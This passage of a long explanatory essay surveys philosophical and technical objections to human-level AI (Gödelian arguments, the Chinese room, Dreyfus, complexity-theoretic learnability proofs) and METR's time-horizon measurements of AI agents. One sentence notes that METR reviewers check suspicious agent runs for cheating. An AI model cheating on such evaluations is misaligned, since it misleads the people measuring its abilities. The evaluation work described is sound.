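If Lucas were right, it would matter little for recursive self-improvement. He calls the question that the machine can't answer correctly "rather niggling", and he grants that a machine might do better than people in nearly every other respect. Such a machine would match people across the general range of cognitive tasks, and an AI researcher doesn't need to prove their own Gödel sentence to design a better model. Lucas even allows that someone might build a system of valves and relays so complicated that it gets the Gödel question right, but he would then call it a mind and no longer a machine in his sense.

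### Could a person be a program without knowing which?

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003), worked out what Gödel's theorems do rule out. Assuming that I can prove only truths, there can't be a program for which all three of these hold:

- I can prove that the program is strong enough for arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything the program proves is something I can prove.
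- The program can prove everything I can.

Lucas rejects the third. Benacerraf points out that someone could equally reject the second, and say that I am a program too complicated for me to see that I can vouch for its results. So perhaps I am a Turing machine but can't find out which one.

Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, answered that his argument is a method for refuting any specific claim about which machine a person is, so his opponent has to make such a claim first. He later added that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the Gödel sentence of a complicated program. But finding the sentence is mechanical once the program is available. It is harder to know that the program is consistent, and help with finding the sentence doesn't establish that.

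Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His basic conclusion, more careful than Lucas's, is that human mathematicians don't use a *knowably* sound algorithm to find mathematical truth. A sound algorithm proves only truths. Many of his critics can accept this conclusion. As Putnam says, a program simulating a mathematician's brain might fill a book the size of the New York telephone directory. People could write it down without understanding it well enough to tell whether it ever proves a falsehood.

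Penrose (1996), replying to his critics in the journal *Psyche*, admits that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched, for three main reasons:

- Mathematicians think they follow ideas they understand, and it would be strange if they were really obeying unfathomable rules.
- Natural selection had no reason to give our ancestors an algorithm that could handle advanced set theory. It could more easily have favoured a general ability to understand.
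- If engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures that produced it, however complicated the finished robot was. Penrose argues that they could use those procedures to construct the formal system that captures the robot's mathematics.

The second reason gives Penrose little support, since natural selection could also have favoured a general-purpose learning algorithm. Putnam's point applies again to the third, because people can build a system without knowing that it is sound. The engineers who train a language model know the training procedure in full and have a copy of the result, but they still can't prove that all the statements it produces will be true.

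### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which most commentators missed. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considered it the more interesting of the two, because it doesn't require anyone to inspect a program and see that it is sound. In Penrose's version, a mathematician considers some formal system F and reasons as follows:

1. I don't know whether F captures all the proofs that people could in principle find. But suppose it does, or "I am F" for short.
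2. Then F is sound, because the methods of proof that people trust are sound.
3. Let F′ be F plus the extra assumption "I am F". Since that assumption is true, F′ is sound too.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, which is exactly the sort of thing F′ ought to be able to do.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same goes for any other formal system.

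Chalmers blames the contradiction on step 2, where the mathematician is certain that human methods of proof are sound. To show this, he considers any reasoner who is completely certain of being consistent and can reason about their own beliefs. Such a reasoner can work out that believing the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" would lead to a contradiction. Since they are certain that they are consistent, they conclude that they don't believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so they now believe it and have contradicted themselves. This happens whether or not the reasoner is a program, so a contradiction of this kind can't show that people aren't programs. Chalmers concludes that perhaps we are sound, but we can't know it beyond all doubt.

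Penrose answers that the reasoner needs to be certain only about statements that a particular Turing machine never halts. "I do not believe this sentence" is not in general a statement of that kind, so the paradox doesn't arise. Mathematicians avoid paradoxes about sets in a similar way, by not reasoning about the set of all sets.

This restriction seems to block Chalmers's paradox, but Penrose's own argument appears to need more than it allows. To trust F′, the mathematician has to trust conclusions drawn from "I am F", which is a claim about the mathematician's own powers of proof rather than about whether some machine halts. If certainty doesn't extend to reasoning about such claims, step 3 has no support.

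So either no program can reproduce human mathematical ability, or people can't be certain that their own mathematical reasoning is sound. The second is much easier to believe, given how often confident mathematicians have been wrong.

### Do proofs found by AI refute the argument?

In 2026 AI systems proved several conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs are not evidence against Lucas's core claim. He granted in 1961 that machines could, in many respects, produce truths of arithmetic far better than people can. Any proof that a computer can check belongs to some formal system, and Gödel's theorems allow a program to find proofs within a system. No number of such proofs could show that a program can prove its own Gödel sentence.

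The AI proofs do count against Penrose's broader view that good mathematics depends on a kind of understanding that no computation can supply. In *The ascendancy of man*, an interview by Kam Patel (1995), Penrose called it "simply wrong" that neural networks trained for long enough would develop qualities that look like human understanding. In his 1996 reply he also denied that a computer-controlled robot could hold the kind of easy, intelligent-sounding conversation he had written for a fictional one. Today's language models are trained neural networks that hold such conversations.

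Penrose expected only that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer without understanding, at least in most cases, and current models do still make odd mistakes. He also argued that a computer with a stored list of correct answers merely relies on the understanding of whoever compiled the list. One could say something similar about a model that learned from human mathematicians' writings, but those writings didn't contain proofs of conjectures that were still open. So either finding such a proof doesn't require understanding in Penrose's sense, or programs can have that understanding.

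*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges Lucas's argument more directly. It accepts that a system can't prove the formula Gödel used to express the system's consistency, but argues that this formula is stronger than consistency itself. On its account, standard arithmetic can verify by a general method that its own derivations don't end in contradiction. If this is right, Lucas can still point to a formula that the program can't prove, but he can't use it to show that the program is unable to verify the consistency of its actual derivations.

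### Is there uncomputable physics in the brain?

Penrose thinks that mathematicians do something no program can do and that brains are physical, so he concludes that some physical process must be uncomputable. Known quantum mechanics isn't enough, because an ordinary computer can calculate its probabilities, however slowly. He therefore proposes a new theory that would combine quantum mechanics with gravity.

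In quantum mechanics a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. Penrose holds that a superposition becomes unstable when it involves enough mass in different places, and that it then collapses into one of the states. He suggests that no program could compute which one. Stuart Hameroff of the University of Arizona suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. They propose that proteins in many microtubules enter a shared superposition, and that the outcome of its collapse adjusts the strengths of synapses across thousands of neurons at once. Penrose acknowledged in 1996 that nobody had found the new theory. He also saw a fundamental problem in explaining how a superposition could survive in microtubules and spread from one neuron to the next.

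In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long such superpositions would last. When a system in a superposition interacts with its surroundings, information about its state spreads to those surroundings and the superposition is soon lost for all practical purposes, a process called decoherence. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have those ions on both sides at once. A single collision with a water molecule fixes an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres.

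Tegmark found decoherence times of about 10^-13 to 10^-20 seconds for neurons and microtubules, whereas the brain processes relevant to thought take about 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds. Even the longest decoherence time is ten billion times shorter than the fastest of these processes. Penrose's new theory doesn't easily avoid this problem, because it also requires that the surroundings don't disturb the superposition much before it collapses on its own.

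Hameroff and the physicist Jack Tuszynski disputed Tegmark's rate. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) found a mistake in the temperature regime they had considered, and raised other problems for the Hameroff–Penrose model. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Henry Stapp pointed out that Tegmark's result doesn't affect his own quantum theory of mind, in which decoherence plays a constructive part. But Stapp's theory doesn't use the quantum effects that quantum computers rely on, so it doesn't support the idea that microtubules are quantum computers.

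Even long-lived superpositions in the brain wouldn't show that thought is uncomputable. Emulating a brain might only require a quantum computer, or much more ordinary computing power. Penrose's case also depends on new physics that is uncomputable, and his main reason for thinking that physics uncomputable is the Gödelian argument.

If Penrose were right, the feasibility premise would be false, though Good's argument could still apply to machines other than ordinary computers. Penrose told Patel that someone who knew how to harness the relevant physics could in principle build a non-human device that was "genuinely intelligent". Chalmers adds that an ordinary AI could help to build one. A program that could observe and manipulate uncomputable processes in nature could assemble a device that uses them, because computability theory limits only what the program can calculate.

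### The Chinese room and the lookup table

Searle's 1980 objection applies however capable a program is. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, he follows the rules, and he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that a computer running the same program would understand Chinese no more than he does, and he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

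The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his brain might then support a second, Chinese-speaking mind that he can't access, just as one computer can run two programs.

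Others suggest that the program should control a robot, so that its symbols connect with things in the world, or that it should simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thinks neither would help, because the robot's camera would just supply more symbols, and someone could carry out the brain simulation with water pipes and valves, which wouldn't understand anything either. Chalmers disagrees about the simulation. He thinks a system that duplicates a brain's internal computational structure as well as its behaviour would also duplicate its understanding and consciousness.

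Block's 1981 example is a machine with hardly any internal structure to duplicate. Programmers list every conversation of up to, say, an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The machine finds the conversation so far in the list and gives the next reply. It could pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block thinks the only intelligence involved is the programmers'.

Nobody could build this machine. If a conversation is a thousand words long and there are ten sensible choices for each word, the list needs 10^1000 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block can accept this, because an imaginary counterexample is enough for his argument that intelligence doesn't consist in behaviour alone. But his conclusion doesn't apply to brain emulations or neural networks, which produce their answers by processing the question rather than by looking up a stored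 conversation.

Even if Searle and Block are both right, people could still pass a note into the Chinese room asking for a better way to train AI models. If the replies are as good as an expert's, engineers can try the method and get a better model. They can then put that model's program into the room and ask again. Whether the method works doesn't depend on whether anything in the room understood it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on what machines can design, so it doesn't require them to be conscious.

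Consciousness or understanding would matter to recursive self-improvement if a system without it eventually did worse research. Penrose claims that it would, while Searle and Block both allow that its behaviour could be just as good.

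## Is human intelligence too complex to engineer?

Someone can accept that the brain is a machine governed by ordinary physics and still doubt that engineers could copy or reinvent something so intricate.

### Can anyone write down what an expert knows?

In the 1960s AI researchers mostly tried to build intelligence by giving a program facts about a subject and rules for reasoning about them. They expected to reach human ability by adding more of both. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this approach in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

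Dreyfus's main point was that experts don't follow rules. A learner driver may change gear at a certain speed because the instructor said so. An experienced driver changes gear when it feels right, given the hill and the sound of the engine, and usually can't explain how. Dreyfus thought the experienced driver had learned to recognise a great many situations and to respond to each one, rather than to follow the same rules faster or better rules unconsciously. If he was right, a programmer who asks experts for their rules will get the rules that beginners use.

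Dreyfus also argued that rules can't capture context. In the sentence "The box was in the pen", an example from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the pen is probably a playpen, because boxes don't fit in fountain pens. A programmer can add a rule about sizes, but in a spy film the fountain pen might well contain a tiny box. So the programmer needs a rule for spy films, and then another rule for when to apply that one. Dreyfus thought the programmer would always need another rule. In his view, people avoid this problem because their bodies and purposes make some things matter and others not. Much of what someone knows about chairs is how to sit in one, which a list of facts about chairs can't replace.

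The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the related point that, to act sensibly, a mind has to work out which of its beliefs a new event affects, and in principle any belief could be relevant to any other. Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that this "frame problem" is computationally intractable in general, but that Fodor didn't claim people always solve it exactly. People often overlook relevant facts, so a program could do the same and still be human-level.

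Dreyfus expected rule-based programs to manage simple games and puzzles but to stall at translating language in context and at recognising distorted patterns. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and AI researchers mocked him when he lost a game to an MIT program two years later. He said he had been describing the state of the art, not predicting the future. He did better on translation and vision, where decades of hand-written rules never produced a good program.

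Programs became good at both after researchers stopped writing the rules. A neural network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them over many examples until most of its outputs are right. Nobody tells it how to distinguish a playpen from a fountain pen. A trained network is more like Dreyfus's experienced driver than like the programs he criticised, yet it still runs on an ordinary computer, as a long series of multiplications and additions. So Dreyfus was largely right about what programmers can't write down, but the title of his book, *What Computers Can't Do*, was too strong.

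In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart were more hopeful about neural networks than about rules, but they saw a new difficulty. Any finite set of examples fits many different patterns, and a network has to pick the one that people would pick. They suspected that it would need human-like needs and a human-like body to do so. Language models are evidence against this, since they have no bodies but usually generalise from text in ways that people find sensible. They may do so because the people who wrote the text had bodies. The objection is stronger for physical work such as plumbing than for AI research, which people do largely at a keyboard.

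### Is the brain too complex to model?

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025). They think human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

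1. AI uses mathematics to model what the human brain does.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
4. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and no such model of a complex system is possible.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

"Complex" is a technical term here. The behaviour of a complex system can depend on much more of its history than the last step or two, and averages over its past can leave out information that matters. Turbulent water is one of the simpler examples. Conversation is also complex in this sense, because what someone means by "fine" may depend on an argument they had last year. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of past conversations, however large, is adequate training material for future ones. They add that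 even an approximate model of a complex system fails, because the model's errors grow exponentially.

Rapaport notices that Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system almost as one that nobody can model predictively. With that definition, premise 4 is trivial and the argument depends on premise 2, so they would have to show that nobody can model the brain predictively, not just that it is very complicated. In the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite, Stefan Thurner and colleagues reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as algorithmic.

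Premise 4 also conflates two claims. Landgrebe and Smith support the first, that no *known* mathematics can model a complex system, with a long survey of existing methods. But their argument needs the second, that no *possible* mathematics can, and they offer no impossibility proof like Turing's halting result. Instead, they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus.

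Even if premise 4 is true, the argument fails without premise 3. Rapaport uses "simulation" for getting the same results by any method, and "emulation" for reproducing the process in detail. A pocket calculator simulates a clerk doing sums, but it doesn't emulate one. Human-level AI only has to get the results, and since people vary a lot in ability, those results can fall anywhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith ask for a model detailed enough to show which cells and molecules produce a given memory. Building a mind doesn't require that much detail, just as flying a balloon doesn't require tracking every atom of gas inside it.

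The exponential errors matter only for predicting what a particular brain will do next. Neurons can behave chaotically anyway, so an emulation only has to do something the original brain might have done.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the other routes to AI fail too, because any AI has to act in a world full of complex systems, including people. They say that self-driving cars, for example, need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. But human drivers don't have that reliability either. They drive with incomplete models of the road and each other, and sometimes crash. A self-driving car that has fewer serious accidents than people do is good enough, even if some of its accidents are of a new kind.

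Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language have not held up well. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network whose replies would suit any conversation. A few months after their book came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Rapaport grants that it arguably gives such replies, though he denies that it understands them. He also doubted in 2023 that neural networks alone would be enough, and expected that researchers would have to combine them with hand-built systems for reasoning and common sense. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that some methods can't work, much as showing that no ladder is long enough to reach the moon doesn't rule out a rocket.

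Some neuroscientists have a similar worry about their own field. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli (2025) argues that complexity barriers may limit how well researchers can ever match behaviour to measurements of the brain. If this is right, people may never understand how a brain produces intelligence. That would rule out understanding the brain first and then building an AI on the same principles. But people could still copy a brain part by part or train a neural network, because neither requires that understanding.

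### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, which Landgrebe and Smith do not. They assume that human thought is a kind of computation, so they accept that a program with human-level intelligence is possible. They claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, meaning that no method is guaranteed to succeed in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

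They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. She can observe as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, with no errors in the data, and can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. Out of a set *B* of possible behaviours, a smaller set *B_s* contains the ones a person might show in that situation. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

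Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, it is 1%. The program has to beat this by a margin *ε*(*n*), which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than every power of *n*. If the margin is 1/*n*², an advantage of one in a million is enough for situations of a thousand bits. The method doesn't have to work every time, provided its chance of success isn't negligible either.

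The proof shows that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also solve another one, called Perfect-vs-Chance, that computer scientists already know to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies random strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some program no longer than *k* predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The proof then goes like this:

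1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method that works on any data.
2. Give it the labelled strings, calling the strings "situations" and the labels "behaviours", and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, then a perfect short program must exist, because otherwise no short program could do so well. If it doesn't, there is very probably no perfect short program.
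5. So Ingenia's method would quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem is hard, she can't have such a method.

The hardness result comes from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as very large sudokus. Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is at least as hard as every problem in NP, provided that random choices are allowed when converting one problem into another. The proof of van Rooij and colleagues therefore needs the assumption that no fast algorithm solves every problem in NP, even if it can make random choices and has a small risk of error (NP ⊄ BPP). Nearly all computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

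Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this theorem that scaling up to situations of human-level complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They infer that any AI systems made in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human until someone tests them rigorously.

### Does the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis matter here?

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is a standard problem in NP that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. The proof checker Lean verified OpenAI's proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm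 for 3-SAT* (2026). The new algorithm takes less than exponential time, but it isn't fast in the sense that the proof of van Rooij and colleagues rules out. P versus NP remains open. Hirahara's theorem still stands, since it doesn't use the refuted hypothesis and NP ⊄ BPP may well still be true.

But the refutation does weaken what van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem. "Intractable" covers any running time that grows faster than every power of *n*. Both 2^*n* and 2^√*n* qualify, but when *n* is 1,000, the first is about 10^301 steps and the second is about 3 billion, which a laptop can run in seconds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason to think that the hard problems in NP take something like 2^*n* steps. Without it, a proof of intractability alone doesn't show that the running time is astronomical. The refutation still doesn't provide a fast way to learn human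 behaviour.

The step from theorem to conclusion has another weakness. In Hirahara's hard cases, the labels follow a very simple rule that depends on whether the sum of certain bits of the string is odd or even. Hirahara points out that *finding* such a rule is easy with school algebra. The only hard part is deciding whether the rule fits into a program below the length limit. An engineer allowed a program about *n* bits longer could easily learn to predict these labels. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia buy more memory, but their proof relies on cases in which a little more memory would solve her problem. Without a length limit, computer scientists can still show that some patterns are hard to learn, but they have to assume that certain kinds of cryptography are secure.

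### Does human behaviour look like the hard cases?

The most damaging reply is Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The proof requires a method that can learn from any data a fast program could generate, but Ingenia only needs a method that can learn from human behaviour. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can learn every possible pattern, but this doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns no method can learn.

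Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would show that no one can feasibly train a program to label the photographs, but researchers trained one in 2012. The proof would apply equally to the trivial task of telling bright images from dark ones. Similarly, 3-SAT is hard in general, but a computer can solve many particular cases immediately.

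Real data has structure that a learning method can exploit. The networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs because an ear is still an ear wherever it appears. Computer scientists call a built-in preference of this kind an inductive bias. Guerzhoy argues that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour in general is learnable. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is, and he accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases for it.

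Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that really is that hard to learn. One candidate is carrying out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. These include encryption, and nobody can learn to predict the output of a good cipher without the key. But other people can't predict it either, so an AI that fails at this is no worse than a person. Guerzhoy adds that learning may become much easier if the data includes the intermediate steps people write down, or computer code for the algorithms they use.

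Existing language models are also hard to reconcile with the strong reading of the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues say that current AI systems fail to meet even Ingenia's very low standard. But nearly every string of a hundred letters is gibberish, so the chance of producing a human-like reply at random is practically zero. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply one time in a hundred would beat chance by a huge margin, and current ones do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that performance will collapse as situations become more complex. Their theorem, however, describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, and doesn't specify the size at which learning should begin to fail. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, points out that results in complexity theory are mostly about such limits, and about methods that must work in every case.

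Van Rooij and colleagues also treat "human-like" and "human-level" as much the same thing, and their theorem is about being human-like. Human-level AI has to match what people can do, but it doesn't have to do it the way they would. A chess program that beats every grandmaster with moves no person would consider fails Ingenia's standard, even though it is better than humans at chess.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, and producing them is intractable, then either the hard problems in NP are easy or something exponentially unlikely happened. He finds it more reasonable to doubt the assumption about NP than to believe in such a fluke, although he mentions that a selection effect could hide one. Van Rooij and colleagues could object that their theorem doesn't apply to evolution, because evolution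 didn't learn by sampling human behaviour. But then it doesn't apply to brain emulation or to an AI that learns by trial and error either, yet they claim that it holds whatever methods Ingenia uses.

### Can a program find uses that nobody listed?

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, 2022) starts from the biological premise that living things survive by finding uses for what is around them. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and someone who wants to fish might tie it to a stick to make a spear. The paper argues that no one can list all the uses of a screwdriver in advance, because they depend on what else is available and what the user wants. It also argues that there is no rule for deriving the next use from the previous ones.

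"How Organisms Come to Know the World" (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that no algorithm can have general intelligence in the way that organisms do, because a program works with a fixed set of symbols and operations that its designers chose. In the paper's example, a robot has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. The robot can't deduce that the block could open them if nothing in its program represents the block as something that can smash things. The paper also argues that a machine has no goals of its own, whereas an organism has to keep itself alive.

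The argument's weak point is the step from "no one can list the uses" to "no program can find them". An alphabet of 26 letters is enough to write books that nobody has thought of. Likewise, a program can work out that the engine block will open a coconut if it represents the block as heavy and hard and can predict what happens when heavy, hard things fall on brittle ones. Its code doesn't need to mention coconut openers. Like people, it may overlook some uses.

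Learning systems do find uses that their designers didn't list. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and the seekers learned to use the ramps to climb over the walls. Later the seekers discovered that they could ride on top of a box to a shelter, which the researchers hadn't known was possible. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that everything the agents found was implicit in the program, because the researchers chose the physics and the goal of the game, but everything people find is implicit in the laws of physics in the same sense.

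If a computer can simulate any physical system closely enough, then it can simulate a person in a workshop, and the simulated person will find new uses for a screwdriver as readily as a real person would. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can reject this conclusion only by denying that a computer can simulate an organism. Their objection therefore needs the same kind of premise as Penrose's, though they base it on how organisms maintain themselves rather than on quantum gravity. An AI also doesn't need to set its own goals to design better AI, because people can give it that goal.

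### What kind of impossibility is each objection about?

Human-level intelligence in software could be impossible because no program can produce it, because any program that did would run too slowly or cost too much, or because people couldn't find such a program. The objections differ in which of these reasons they rely on.

| Objection | What can't be done | Sense of "possible" it denies |
|---|---|---|
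| Dreyfus | Write skill down as rules, or train human judgement without a human body | Whether people can find the program |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Model the brain mathematically | Presented as whether any program could do it, but the evidence is about what people can find with known methods |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Learn human behaviour from data in feasible time | Whether people can find the program |
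| Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman | Find unlisted uses by following an algorithm | Whether any program could do it |

The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is about the time Ingenia spends looking for the program, and it holds even if the program, once found, would run quickly. Guerzhoy reports that a surprising number of sceptical arguments about language models are, like this one, about whether a system can learn something from a feasible amount of data.

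Except for Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's, these objections are mainly about the search for a program. A search that is too hard for human researchers working alone might be feasible with help from a capable AI that is still below human level. Only van Rooij and colleagues claim to have ruled out even that, and their proof would do so only if human behaviour were as hard to learn as the hardest patterns a program can generate.

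## How close has software come to human-level generality?

Most objections to human-level software are about whether people could find the program, so existing programs are relevant evidence. Software now finishes long programming tasks and proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it still does badly at some things an ordinary new employee can do within their first month.

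### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it because a score of 70% on a benchmark means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

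1. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success on a task of length *t*:

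P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The formula gives one-half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, *b*, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 0.9 would have about a 78% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be only 51 minutes.

A four-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by the time people need to do it, though it is often taken to mean that the agent can work alone for four hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

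| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (5.3 h to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | at least 16 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

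The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound because METR was running out of hard tasks. When METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer tasks. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is from The Information, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The GPT-6 Astra figure is rough and comes from a different set of tasks, so the last row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others.

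### How much does the trend show?

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of cheap ways to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The Information's figure for November 2026 was 3.6 months, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by then.

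Forecasters have tended to guess too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. By early March she already thought this much too conservative.

The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. In 2026, METR cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% after finding a mistake in its curve fitting.

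Equal gains on the chart also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Extending the line to tasks that take people a year assumes that difficulty doesn't start to rise faster as tasks get longer.

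### What would an unlimited horizon leave out?

Even an infinite METR time horizon wouldn't show that an AI had human-level intelligence, according to the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares the horizon to an engineer's "mean time between failures". If a machine goes from one mistake every hundred hours to one every thousand, then to none, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%. Likewise, an AI with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's set perfectly, at any length. It might still be unable to learn from experience, learn from few examples or think of anything original, because the tasks don't test those abilities.

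METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, and a program can score the answers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The people it times are closer to a new contractor than to someone who knows the project.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that models' time horizons are much shorter on real work than benchmarks predict. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work to estimate the models' horizons on that work. At 80% success, these were roughly 12 to 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons that the models' general benchmark scores would predict on METR's tasks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

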